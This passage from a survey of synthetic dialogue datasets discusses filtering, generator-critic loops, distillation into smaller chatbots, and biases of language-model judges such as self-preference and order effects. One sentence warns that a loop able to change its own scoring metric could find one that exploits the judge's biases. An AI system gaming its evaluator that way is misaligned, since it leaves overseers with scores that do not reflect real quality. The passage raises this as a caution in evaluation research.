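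Part of the increase in the share of distinct triples probably comes from how it was measured. Each pair of event and relation had about 5.6 different endings on average before filtering, but about 2.2 after the strictest filter. With fewer endings to compare, fewer will overlap, so even deleting triples at random would raise the share.

### Setting the cutoff with conformal filtering

West and colleagues chose cutoffs and then measured the results. In conformal filtering, the user instead decides how many errors to tolerate, and the method calculates a cutoff. *Filtering with Confidence* (Wu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to generated symptom descriptions, research abstracts and tweets.

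The method needs two judges, one cheap and one more reliable. For the symptom descriptions, GPT-4.1 nano wrote five new sentences for each original. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheap judge, scored all the new sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reference judge, scored only the new sentences for 100 of the originals. Any sentence it scored below 0.5 counted as bad.

In the simplest version, the program finds a cutoff for each of those 100 originals, which is the lowest Flash score that lets through no more than an allowed number of bad sentences, ρ. To stay within that limit for at least 90% of new originals, the program sorts the cutoffs in ascending order and uses the 91st. The cutoff for a new original from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than the 91st is at least 91/101, or about 90.1%.

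Some texts are harder to judge than others, so Wu and colleagues use a version that adjusts the cutoff to each text. Its guarantee for any particular kind of text is only approximate.

If ρ is 1, the guarantee allows at most one bad sentence each for about 90% of the originals and sets no limit for the other 10%. With 1,000 originals and five sentences each, the worst case would be 900 × 1 + 100 × 5 = 1,400 bad sentences out of 5,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro determines which sentences count as bad, so any errors it makes remain. The guarantee also assumes that the new texts resemble the ones used to set the cutoff. A new topic or generator could break that assumption, and Gemini would then have to score a new sample.

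Classifiers trained on the filtered data scored up to 3 percentage points higher across the three text tasks than those trained without generated text. Using all the generated text without filtering helped with the symptom descriptions but not with the abstracts or tweets. The filter reduced variety slightly. The entropy of the symptom data fell from 8.52 to 8.02, which was still above the original data's 6.92. Wu and colleagues didn't test conversations, where the reference judgements would be harder to make.

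### Why open conversation is harder to filter

WeakDAP can check a generated turn because the prompt contains the right answer. If the prompt specifies happiness, for example, an angry turn is wrong. An open conversation has no single right answer. When Priya confesses to bending the ladder, Tom can laugh, get annoyed, ask if she is hurt or change the subject, and any of these could be a good reply.

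A label filter can therefore reject good conversation. In one WeakDAP example, Alice wishes Bob success with his new law office, and GPT-J is prompted for another happy turn from her. Its suggestions included "You know, you seem quite different", which the filter dropped for not being happy. The line is useless as training data for recognising happiness, but it could make a conversation between old friends more interesting.

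A label filter can also accept bad conversation. If the prompt asks for a sad turn, the filter can accept one in which Tom sadly apologises for damage that Priya did, because the emotion is correct even though the story is wrong. The WeakDAP paper acknowledges that it had not yet found a suitable feedback mechanism for generating responses. It also suggests that rewriting whole trajectories might work better for generating responses because it produces more varied dialogue, although this method was usually worse for recognising emotions.

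West and colleagues trained their critic on a label as broad as "acceptable", but their raters judged one short statement at a time and still agreed only moderately. A single label for a whole conversation would mix several judgements that people weigh differently, since a conversation can be coherent but dull, or lively but inconsistent. Narrower questions are easier to turn into labels. For example, a classifier could learn from human judgements whether a speaker has contradicted what they said three turns earlier, because that question usually has a right answer, unlike the question of whether their reply was the best one.

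## Loops in which language models judge the conversations

Researchers can give a prompted critic a new criterion just by adding a question to its prompt. In a generator-critic loop, one model writes candidate conversations, critics choose among them, and the chosen ones guide the next round of writing. Jandaghi and colleagues used such a loop to create Synthetic-Persona-Chat, after expanding and pairing the personas.

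### One round of Synthetic-Persona-Chat

1. **Generate.** The program picks five conversations at random from a pool and puts them in a prompt, together with their speakers' profiles. It then adds the profiles of a new pair. A model with 24 billion parameters writes several candidate conversations for them.
2. **Remove.** A faithfulness critic looks for contradictions between each candidate and the profiles, and a toxicity critic looks for harmful content. The program discards any candidate that fails either test.
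3. **Compare.** Five quality critics compare the remaining candidates two at a time. They judge depth, coherence, consistency, diversity and likability.
4. **Add.** The candidate with the most support joins the pool, so it can serve as an example in the next round.

The critics are the same 24-billion-parameter model with different prompts. The paper says the critics' choices "fine-tune" the generator, which normally means changing its weights. But the steps it describes change only the examples, so the generator presumably has the same weights in round three as in round one.

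The pool can quickly fill with the model's writing. If it started with 100 human conversations and one round added 900 winning conversations, all five examples would be model-written in 59% of the next prompts (0.9⁵).

An invented case shows how the vote works. Ines is a pharmacist with a doberman, and Marek is a truck driver with two cats. The model writes four candidates, but in one of them Marek says he is allergic to cats and has never owned one, so the faithfulness critic removes it. That leaves three:

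- **A:** They list their jobs and pets and agree that animals are wonderful.
- **B:** Ines admits that her doberman hides from the neighbour's cat, and Marek says his cats would make it worse.
- **C:** Marek describes how lonely it is to drive at night, but halfway through they start discussing dog food for no reason.

| Critic | A or B | A or C | B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | B | C | C |
| Coherence | B | A | B |
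| Consistency | A | A | B |
| Diversity | B | C | B |
| Likability | B | A | B |
| Majority | B, 4–1 | A, 3–2 | B, 4–1 |

B wins both of its comparisons and joins the pool. Without B, the dull but tidy A would have won. Coherence and consistency are closely related, so a tidy conversation is likely to get both votes. No critic is used to check whether people really talk like that. A majority can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the program needs a way to choose a winner when this happens.

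### The faithfulness condition

Jandaghi and colleagues define a faithful conversation as one that makes no sentence in either speaker's profile less likely:

P(π|D) ≥ P(π) for every π in U₁ ∪ U₂

- **π** is a persona sentence, such as "I am a vegetarian".
- **D** is the conversation.
- **U₁** and **U₂** are the two profiles.
- **P(π)** is the probability that an inference model gives to the sentence before it reads the conversation.
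- **P(π|D)** is the probability it gives to the sentence afterwards.

A conversation can count as faithful even if it ignores a persona sentence completely. Suppose a speaker's persona includes being vegetarian, and the inference model starts with a probability of 0.05 that this is true. If the speaker says he loves steak, the probability might fall to 0.01, and the conversation is unfaithful. If nobody mentions food, the probability stays at 0.05, and the conversation counts as faithful.

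The condition is also stricter than a ban on contradictions. A speaker who talks about a fishing trip is probably a little less likely to be vegetarian, so the conversation fails the condition, even though some vegetarians fish.

The critic is prompted to say whether the conversation contradicts either profile and why, rather than calculate any of these probabilities. The prompt includes a few examples with answers. This check catches the steak but probably misses the fishing trip. In a sample conversation in the paper, a speaker whose profile contains "I am unsociable" says he loves concerts, then agrees to go skiing at the weekend with someone he has just met. Nothing he says strictly contradicts the profile, but his replies make that sentence less likely to be true.

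One example in the prompt may teach the critic to accept a serious mistake. User 1's profile mentions *David Copperfield*, a twin brother, being very short, baking cakes and winning tap-dance competitions, but in the conversation user 2 claims all five. The example's answer is that there is no contradiction, because user 2 could be short too. That is logically correct, but the model has given user 1's details to user 2, as OPT-30B did when it swapped Alice's and Bob's roles in PLACES.

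Even so, the faithfulness critic helped the conversations reflect their speakers' profiles. Jandaghi and colleagues generated 200 conversations without it and asked annotators which of eight persona sentences they could infer about a speaker from the conversation. Four of the sentences came from the speaker's profile and four were distractors, some of them negations of the real ones. With the critic, 78.5% of the selected sentences came from the right profile, compared with 66.1% without it and the 50% expected from random selection.

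The critic also raised the share of real persona sentences that annotators recognised, from 23.1% to 36.4%. Almost two-thirds still went unrecognised, so much of each profile either didn't appear in the conversation or appeared too indirectly to notice.

### How accurate are the quality critics?

The five quality criteria come from FED (Fine-grained Evaluation of Dialog), a benchmark in which people rated 125 whole conversations. Jandaghi and colleagues paired these conversations and measured how often each critic picked the one that people had rated higher.

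| Critic | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| Depth | 84% |
| Coherence | 96% |
| Consistency | 92% |
| Diversity | 92% |
| Likability | 88% |

These scores are high, but the benchmark is small. All five are multiples of 4%, as would happen if the test used only 25 pairs. The best and worst critics would then differ by three pairs.

The test may also have been easier than the critics' task in the loop. Two benchmark conversations can differ greatly in quality, while the candidates in the loop come from the same model, with the same personas and examples. A critic that can tell a good conversation from a poor one may still do little better than chance with two similar ones.

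### Three rounds of human tests

After each round, annotators saw a synthetic conversation next to a PersonaChat conversation for the same pair of personas. They could mark one, both or neither as machine-written. Three annotators judged each of the 200 pairs of conversations in a round, and the majority decided. Jandaghi and colleagues first called this a Turing test, but the abstract of their published version calls it an "AI detection test", which is a better description because nobody talked to the model.

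| Conversations | Synthetic one picked out | Human one picked out | Tie | Faithfulness | Annotators | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 17.2% | 30.1% | 52.7% | 78.5% | 50 | 0.41 |
| Round 2 | 18.5% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 80.5% | 40 | 0.48 |
| Round 3 | 8.8% | 35.2% | 56.0% | 76.6% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Round 3, new personas | 8.0% | 32.7% | 59.3% | – | 24 | 0.56 |
| 540-billion-parameter model, one round | 11.5% | 39.0% | 49.5% | – | 36 | 0.49 |

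The share of synthetic conversations that annotators picked out rose slightly in round two and then halved in round three. The progress looks steadier when ties are excluded, with the share falling from 36% in round one to 27% in round two and 20% in round three.

The result for round three is also the least reliable. It came from only 11 annotators, compared with 50 in round one, and they agreed with each other much less, as measured by κ (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The drop from 18.5% to 8.8% could partly reflect the change of annotators. Faithfulness fell by almost four points in the same round, so the conversations that were harder to detect weren't more faithful to their personas.

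Jandaghi and colleagues conclude that people judged 91% of the synthetic conversations to be as human-like as the human ones. That figure includes ties, which can also mean that annotators thought both conversations were machine-written. In every round, annotators mistook the human conversation for a machine's more often than they correctly identified the synthetic one. PersonaChat's crowdworkers wrote the human conversations while working through a list of facts about an invented character, which can make a person's writing seem machine-written.

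The larger model's 39.0% is calculated by subtracting its other two figures from 100%. Jandaghi and colleagues ran the larger model for only one round, and annotators picked out 11.5% of its conversations. The smaller model did worse than this after one and two rounds but better after three, at 8.8%. The researchers present this as evidence that a loop can make up for a model's smaller size. However, with 200 pairs, the difference is only about five conversations, which could easily be due to chance.

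### Toxicity fell in the first round

Jandaghi and colleagues used Perspective, an online tool that scores text for toxicity, to compare PersonaChat with the synthetic conversations. It rated 53 items in PersonaChat as strongly toxic, three in the first round of synthetic conversations, and one in each of the next two rounds. PersonaChat had 4,448 items with a medium score, compared with 1,192 in round one and 1,088 in round three.

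Almost all of the improvement therefore came before the loop had selected any of its own conversations to use as examples. The researchers attribute it to the safety measures built into the model. They removed the remaining strongly toxic conversations before releasing the dataset. One of these contained a restaurant worker's complaint that the boss is "a real jerk", a common kind of remark in conversations about work.

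### When the critic and the generator are the same model

Jandaghi and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model to write and judge the conversations limits the quality of the dataset. If the model can't identify a doberman as a dog, it can write a conversation in which a doberman lays eggs, and then accept it.

A better-known problem is self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own text too highly. In this narrow sense, it can't decide which candidate wins within the loop, because the same model wrote them all. It matters more when a model compares synthetic conversations with human ones. GPT-Score, an automatic method in which a language model answers questions about a text, gave Synthetic-Persona-Chat 64.25 points for consistency and the human-written PersonaChat only 3.47. Human annotators did not find a gap nearly that large.

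Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answers may really be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's scores for its own answers with reference judgements of their quality. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, took another approach. They had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions and rank all eight answers to each, without knowing who wrote them. The measure of bias compares rankings of the same answer:

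bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is +2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32.

Counting how often each model preferred its own answers would have given very different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing answers, but most other judges also put them first, so its bias was only 0.97. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answers in just 18.8% of comparisons, yet it ranked them higher than the other judges did.

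Ansari and colleagues found a smaller bias, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, in conversations between a model acting as a doctor and a simulated patient. It didn't clearly change as the conversations grew from two turns to eight. Removing the scoring criteria or revealing the models' names made little difference. The study has no completed physician ratings, so it shows that models rank their own work higher than other models do, but not whose rankings are right.

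A judge can also favour answers from models in its own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models compared answers that other models had written. An answer received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from the other three judges. Comparing different judges on the same family's answers prevents a judge from looking biased just because its family writes good answers.

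### Do judges prefer familiar text?

Judges may prefer answers from their own model family because they favour text they find predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) tested eight models and found that they rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the models had written it. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, judges gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured preference for their own family by 61%, but such a correlation can't prove that predictability caused the preference.

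In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list, so no judge could favour its own way of writing. With the sources hidden, self-preference disappeared. It returned when the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own, even if the label was false. Ansari and colleagues saw no such increase when they revealed the real names, perhaps because a judge gets a weaker cue from seeing its name in a list of eight than from being told that a selection is its own.

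A preference for familiar text would affect Synthetic-Persona-Chat even though the same model writes all the candidates. The critics would tend to choose the most predictable candidate, and the generator would then receive five predictable conversations as examples. Each round could make the dataset more typical of the model's writing. Jandaghi and colleagues didn't test for this.

A judge's verdict can also depend on the order in which it sees the answers, which could distort a loop. Awuni and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, and 55.4% of the verdicts changed with the order. Synthetic-Persona-Chat's quality critics may have the same problem, since they compare "Conversation 1" with "Conversation 2". Asking every question in both orders would expose these reversals, but it would double the number of comparisons and turn many of them into ties.

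In Ansari and colleagues' eight-turn conversations, doubling the length of the doctor's replies was also associated with a rank 2.7 places better. Synthetic-Persona-Chat's prompt specifies six or seven turns, but the finished conversations average 11.8 turns per speaker. If the dataset's critics also favor longer conversations, that could help explain the difference.

### Do mixed panels help?

One remedy is to use judges from several model families. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, compared a panel of smaller models with a single large judge on six datasets. The panel performed better, was less biased towards particular models, and cost less than a seventh as much. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models on custom tasks, also uses a mixed panel, and found that the choice of families matters more than the number of judges. Awuni and colleagues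 found that different combinations of judges changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel with equal representation.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. The usual formula for the effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.46, five judges are worth 1.8 votes and 32 judges are worth 2.1. No number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.46, or about 2.2.

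That example is close to a real result. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on three tasks about what follows from a short text, and found that their combined votes were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes. The researchers also took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. This raised their measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed were accurate but largely duplicated other members' judgements.

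Synthetic-Persona-Chat's five quality critics share all their weights, so their errors probably overlap even more than those of different models. They are asked different questions, which should make their errors somewhat more independent, but if the model misreads a joke as an insult, all five votes may be affected.

Mixed panels can't remove a bias that all the models share. If models from every family score long, polished replies higher, a panel will choose those replies with more confidence. None of these studies tested whether a mixed panel produces better conversations when its choices feed back into a generator.

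### Review-Instruct: critics who write the next question

*Review-Instruct* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used critics from several model families in a different kind of loop. It extended each of 52,000 single requests and answers from Alpaca, a dataset for training assistants, into a conversation. One model, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, played both the "chairman", who asks the questions, and the "candidate", who answers them. Three larger models, Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek-2.5 and Llama-3.1-70B, reviewed each answer.

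The chairman moves to a related subject if the reviewers' comments are mostly positive, and asks about a weakness if the reviewers find one. In one example, the candidate writes a short program to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the chairman then asks how the program could handle input that isn't a number. Each request gets two follow-ups, making a three-turn conversation. The researchers didn't filter anything, so bad answers stayed in the data along with the questions they led to.

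They tested the method by training the same base model, LLaMA2-13B, on different versions of the data. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to score replies in short conversations from 1 to 10, and MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options. The last column shows the share of third-turn questions that GPT-4o rated hard.

| Training data | MT-Bench | MMLU-Pro | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
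| Single turns, similar amount of text | 6.40 | 19.3% | – |
| Conversations without reviews | 6.52 | 22.9% | 4.2% |
| One reviewer | 7.13 | 26.7% | 22.3% |
| Three reviewers | 7.20 | 29.7% | 51.1% |

The first reviewer produced most of the improvement on MT-Bench. The other two added only 0.07 points there, but made more difference to MMLU-Pro scores and to the difficulty of the questions. Reviews also broadened the range of subjects and skills. Without reviews, follow-up questions introduced 34% of the distinct labels in the data, compared with 46% with one reviewer and 53% with three.

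The experiment doesn't show that mixing model families helped, because it didn't include a comparison with three reviewers from the same family. The reviewers were also more capable than the model that asked and answered the questions, so their comments may have added knowledge that it lacked. Wu and colleagues warn that reviewers that consistently favour one style could make the conversations increasingly one-sided.

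Their human evaluation suggests that relying on one automatic judge is unwise. With GPT-4o as judge, the finished model won at least 65% of the time against each of four rivals. When four volunteers judged 80 comparisons with one of those rivals, LLaMA2-13B-Chat, they preferred the finished model in 39, LLaMA2-13B-Chat in 31, and neither in 10.

Synthetic-Persona-Chat would need different reviewers from those suited to assistant conversations. "Your answer lacks detail" is useful criticism of an assistant, but a chat between friends becomes tiring when one of them probes the weaknesses of every remark.

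### Letting the metric evolve

Both loops keep the same criteria from round to round. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Turn Task-Oriented Dialogue Synthesis for Realistic Reasoning*, Zhu and Yang (2026) also searched for better criteria. They generated 500 conversations between a simulated user and an assistant on practical subjects such as business travel expenses, then wrote reasoning questions about the conversations to test other models.

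They call their method trilevel optimisation because it solves three problems, each inside the next:

- **Inner level:** Find the prompt settings that produce the best single exchanges, according to the current metric.
- **Middle level:** Find the settings that produce the best whole conversations, given the solution to the inner problem.
- **Outer level:** Find the metric that leads to the best conversations, according to a separate language model that scores the results.

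Qwen-Max, the model that wrote the conversations, is available only as a service, so the program can't look inside it to calculate how a prompt setting affects the score. Instead, it estimates the effect by trial:

estimated slope = [f(θ + μu) − f(θ)] / μ × u

Here θ stands for the current settings, u is a random direction, μ is the size of a small step, and f is the metric, defined so that lower is better. If a small step lowers f, the program moves the settings further in that direction.

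The metric is a formula that combines simpler measures, such as Distinct-n, using mathematical operations. The program starts with random formulas, tunes the prompts with each one, and keeps the formula that leads to the highest-scoring conversations. It then copies that formula, changes one of its parts or creates a new one, and tries again.

Zhu and Yang compared the evolved metric with three fixed ones. Qwen-Max scored the resulting conversations from 1 to 5.

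| Metric used for tuning | Average | Fluency | Coherence | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.46 | 3.08 | 4.33 | 2.96 |
| TF-IDF (word weighting) | 3.57 | 3.28 | 4.35 | 3.10 |
| Embedding similarity | 3.80 | 3.50 | 4.90 | 3.00 |
| Distinct-n | 3.82 | 3.50 | 4.91 | 3.07 |
| Evolved | 4.01 | 4.02 | 4.90 | 3.12 |

Tuning the prompts with Distinct-n produced about two-thirds of the total gain. The evolved metric added 0.19 points to the average, nearly all of it from fluency. Diversity hardly changed under any metric.

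These scores are weak evidence of better conversations, because Qwen-Max was judging its own writing and no people rated the dialogues in this comparison. The procedure also uses a language model's scores to choose which metric to keep, so higher scores from a language model are close to what the procedure was designed to produce. An outside check is especially important when a loop can change its own criteria, because the loop could find a metric that exploits the judge's biases.

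The ablation study adds parts of the system one at a time but leaves out the optimisation, so no judge had scored the conversations. It tests grounding, which is what the simulated user knows before the conversation starts. With only a general scenario, some conversations were identical, and the average cosine similarity across all conversations was 0.921. Giving each user an identity and a problem to solve lowered the similarity to 0.830, and adding a history of actions lowered it to 0.813. The number of different topics rose from 65 to 75 and then to 83.

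## Training smaller dialogue models on the generated conversations

Training a smaller dialogue model on generated conversations tests them more directly than having judges read and rate them, since most researchers built their datasets to train models.

### Why the teacher's text is enough

In the classic form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the two models:

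H(P_t, P_s) = −Σ P_t(y) log P_s(y)

Here y is a possible output, P_t(y) is the teacher's probability for it, and P_s(y) is the student's. The value is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The sum has ten terms if the models sort pictures into ten classes, but if they write text, y can be any string of words, and there are far too many terms to add up.

West and colleagues therefore treat the same quantity as an expected value:

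H(P_t, P_s) = E[−log P_s(y)], with y drawn from P_t

The teacher generates many outputs, and training lowers the average of −log P_s(y) over them, where P_s(y) is the probability the student assigns to output y. Outputs with a higher probability under the teacher appear more often, so the average doesn't need to be weighted by the teacher's probabilities.

Suppose Tom has three possible replies to Priya's confession about the ladder. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the student gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The exact cross-entropy, using natural logarithms, is 1.06. Ten replies sampled from the teacher might split six, three and one, which gives an estimate of 0.95. More samples would tend to bring the estimate closer to 1.06. The student can lower the exact cross-entropy to 1.03 by matching the teacher's probabilities.

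West and colleagues could not have used the first formula anyway, because it requires GPT-3's full probabilities, which OpenAI didn't give customers. The second requires only text, and ordinary training on generated conversations already minimises it.

The two formulas agree exactly only if the samples come from the teacher's unaltered probabilities, which is rare. For SODA, Kim and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.95, penalised words that had already appeared, and then filtered the results. A student trained on SODA therefore imitates a modified version of GPT-3.5's distribution. West and colleagues see such selection as an advantage, because it lets them pass on one ability and leave out the rest.

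### Students that beat their teacher

West and colleagues trained GPT2-XL, a model about a hundredth the size of GPT-3, on their machine-written facts about everyday life. They then used it to complete 1,000 facts about events from the older, human-written collection, and people judged its answers.

| Model | Training data | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | No extra training | 45.1% |
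| GPT-3 | Examples in the prompt only | 73.3% |
| GPT2-XL | Machine-written facts, unfiltered | 78.4% |
| GPT2-XL | Human-written facts | 81.5% |
| GPT2-XL | Machine-written facts, moderate filter | 82.9% |
| GPT2-XL | Machine-written facts, strict filter | 87.5% |

Even the student model trained on unfiltered facts beat GPT-3, which had generated them. West and colleagues suggested two reasons but didn't test either. The student may not learn some of GPT-3's mistakes, perhaps because a small model mainly picks up patterns that recur across millions of facts. The student also has only one task, while GPT-3 has to handle any kind of text.

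The best student's 14-point lead over GPT-3 doesn't come from distillation alone, because a critic trained on thousands of human judgements had filtered the student's data. GPT-3's answers were not filtered in this test. West and colleagues didn't test GPT-3 with the critic because the critic might reject every answer to a question. The five-point lead of the student trained on unfiltered data is a fairer comparison, but even that lead seems to be over the smaller version of GPT-3 that wrote the second halves of the facts, rather than the largest one.

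Completing a one-line fact is also much narrower than holding a conversation, so a dialogue student has less to gain from specialising.

### COSMO's training

Kim and colleagues trained a chatbot called COSMO to show what SODA could do. They started from T5, an existing language model, in versions with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. COSMO learned to write the next reply from three inputs:

- **The story**, such as the two or three sentences about Madeleine and her coach.
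- **A role instruction**, such as "Imagine you are Madeleine and speak to her coach".
- **The conversation so far.**

Most conversations outside SODA come without a story or assigned roles. To prepare COSMO for them, its training randomly omitted the story 30% of the time and the role instruction 50% of the time. If these choices were independent, 35% of training examples included both and 15% included neither.

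Kim and colleagues trained COSMO on *ProsocialDialog* as well as SODA, because chatbots often agree with offensive remarks. In *ProsocialDialog*, crowdworkers reply constructively to objectionable statements. Kim and colleagues converted the dataset's social rules into short stories to match SODA's format. In one story, COSMO is gently trying to persuade a friend that not all men are violent. Adding *ProsocialDialog* also restored some of the objections to prejudice that SODA's safety filters may have removed.

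*ProsocialDialog* has about 58,000 conversations, about 4% of the combined total, so it probably had little effect on COSMO's replies about everyday topics such as dinner or homework. But people wrote the constructive replies in *ProsocialDialog*, so COSMO did not learn from synthetic text alone. None of the published comparisons includes a version of COSMO trained only on SODA.

### COSMO against its rivals

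Judges read the start of a conversation and chose between two possible next replies. Kim and colleagues generally used 100 conversations and three judges per comparison. The table shows how often the judges preferred COSMO's reply. The last two rows are for the larger version of COSMO, and the others are for the 3-billion-parameter version.

| Conversations from | Rival | Natural | Consistent | Specific | Overall |
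|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | BlenderBot-3B | 77% | 74% | 61% | 72% |
| DailyDialog | GODEL | 87% | 86% | 85% | 86% |
| DailyDialog | Koala-7B | 70% | 66% | 70% | 71% |
| DailyDialog | Vicuna-7B | 58% | 58% | 56% | 58% |
| DailyDialog | Original human reply | 57% | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| BlendedSkillTalk | BlenderBot-3B | 68% | 65% | 60% | 64% |
| BlendedSkillTalk | Koala-7B | 74% | 73% | 65% | 75% |
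| BlendedSkillTalk | Vicuna-7B | 57% | 53% | 55% | 54% |
| SODA | BlenderBot-3B | 79% | 83% | 75% | 83% |
| SODA | GPT-3.5, the teacher | 50% | 54% | 69% | 53% |
| SODA | ChatGPT, December 2022 | 61% | 51% | 30% | 50% |

The most impressive result is probably that COSMO beat BlenderBot, a model of the same size, on BlendedSkillTalk, even though BlenderBot had trained on that dataset and COSMO had not.

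Kim and colleagues say that COSMO won by more than 40% on average. Its overall margins over the four rival chatbots on DailyDialog average 43.5 percentage points, but only 34 if GODEL is excluded. The margin over Vicuna, the strongest of the four, is only 16 points.

These rivals date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't show how a student trained on SODA would compare with a current model. The results also don't isolate the effect of the data, because COSMO differed from most of the rivals in its underlying model as well. BlenderBot and GODEL had learned largely from Reddit, while Koala and Vicuna were versions of Meta's LLaMA trained on people's conversations with assistants. GODEL, like COSMO, started from T5, but no rival was a copy of COSMO trained on human conversations.

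Koala, Vicuna and ChatGPT were also given an unfamiliar task. They were prompted to write the most appropriate next line in a chat between two people, in no more than three sentences. Judges found ChatGPT's replies much more specific than COSMO's but less natural, which Kim and colleagues attribute to ChatGPT's training to be helpful and informative.

COSMO's replies beat the human ones in DailyDialog only narrowly, and DailyDialog's textbook lines are not hard to beat. In one conversation, a speaker says they eat only fruit, vegetables and chicken, and the other asks how they stick to that. The original reply, that fruit and vegetables are really good for you, doesn't answer the question. COSMO replies that it tries to get enough variety to avoid getting sick of the same food.

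Kim and colleagues repeated several comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge. They warned that it might favour COSMO, which was trained on another GPT model's writing. On DailyDialog, however, GPT-4 chose COSMO over every rival except GODEL slightly less often than people did. It chose COSMO over the human reply 52% of the time.

All of these tests judge one reply at a time, so a chatbot can do well on them and still repeat itself or forget details, such as which speaker owns a dog, in a longer conversation.

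### The same chatbot with different training data

Chen and colleagues ran a smaller but better controlled experiment with the PLACES conversations. They trained separate copies of a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot model on DailyDialog, Topical-Chat and PLACES, with the same number of examples each time. People then chatted with the three chatbots and rated them.

| Rating | PLACES | DailyDialog | Topical-Chat |
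|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3.68 | 3.52 | 3.57 |
| Coherent | 3.68 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| Engaging | 3.65 | 3.73 | 3.88 |
| Non-repetitive | 3.40 | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| Consistent | 3.32 | 3.35 | 3.65 |
| Interesting | 3.30 | 3.35 | 3.86 |
| Intelligent | 3.24 | 3.41 | 3.55 |

The only statistically significant difference was in interestingness, where Topical-Chat scored higher. The three datasets may still differ in quality. The PLACES chatbot scored 0.33 points below the Topical-Chat one for consistency and 0.31 below it for intelligence, and the test may have been too small to confirm gaps of that size. BlenderBot could also hold a conversation before any of this training, which would make the three copies more alike.

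Chen and colleagues also measured how well each chatbot predicted human conversations from a dataset it had not trained on. The chatbot trained on synthetic PLACES conversations did better than the chatbots trained on human ones. Its perplexity on DailyDialog was 87.1 (lower is better), compared with 120.2 for the chatbot trained on Topical-Chat. On Topical-Chat, its perplexity was 37.1, compared with 43.3 for the chatbot trained on DailyDialog.

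DailyDialog inspired the format of the PLACES conversations, which may explain part of the first result, but the second is harder to explain that way. However, the DailyDialog chatbot scored higher on Topical-Chat when measured by ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a chatbot's reply shares with the human one.

### A student that could not predict human conversations

Synthetic-Persona-Chat did much worse in a similar test. Jandaghi and colleagues trained three kinds of model on it and on PersonaChat. The generator writes the next line. The ranker, a neural network, picks the right line from a list. The third method, which uses no neural network, finds the most similar line in the training data and picks the option closest to that line's reply. None of the models in this table received the speakers' personas.

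| Training data → test data | Generator's perplexity | Ranker correct | Word search correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat → PersonaChat | 122.5 | 14.2% | 18.7% |
| Synthetic → PersonaChat | 1,032 | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| Synthetic → synthetic | 5.24 | 64.2% | 19.9% |

A perplexity of 5.24 means that the generator typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 19%. On human conversations, that probability fell to about 0.1%. For the generator trained on PersonaChat, it was 0.8%, which is still poor but eight times higher.

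Jandaghi and colleagues conclude from the good scores on synthetic data that its conversations are more coherent. If each line follows sensibly from the last, the next one should be easier to guess.

Merely predictable text would produce equally good scores. In the sample conversation that ends with plans to go skiing, one speaker responds to a list of bands with "Those are all great bands! I love them too", and the other says nearly the same thing after another list. A student model soon learns that enthusiastic agreement is likely to come next.

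Both explanations could be partly right, but predictability accounts better for the figure of 1,032. Coherent training data shouldn't make human conversation so hard to predict. A student model that has seen mostly polite agreement, however, will give very little probability to a typo, a joke or an abrupt change of subject. The word search did equally well with either dataset, which suggests that the datasets cover similar subjects but differ in conversational style.

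The table lacks the most useful test, which is to train a model on PersonaChat and test it on the synthetic conversations. If that model also had much lower perplexity on the synthetic lines than on human ones, the synthetic text would be easy to predict whichever dataset a model was trained on. The exact figures are also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper the perplexities without personas are 65.57 for PersonaChat and 5.54 for Synthetic-Persona-Chat.

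The contrast with PLACES may come from the models being trained as much as from the data. BlenderBot had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, while Jandaghi and colleagues' generator appears to have been trained on these dialogues alone. Synthetic conversations may work well as extra training for a model already trained on human writing, but badly as a model's only training data.

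### SODA in a 2025 student

*Reading Between the Lines* (Ebert, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used SODA for a different task, reconstructing what one person said when only the other person's side is available, as might happen with smart glasses that record only the wearer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to fill in a missing turn from the turns immediately before and after it. SODA supplied some of the training data, and the tests used human conversations.

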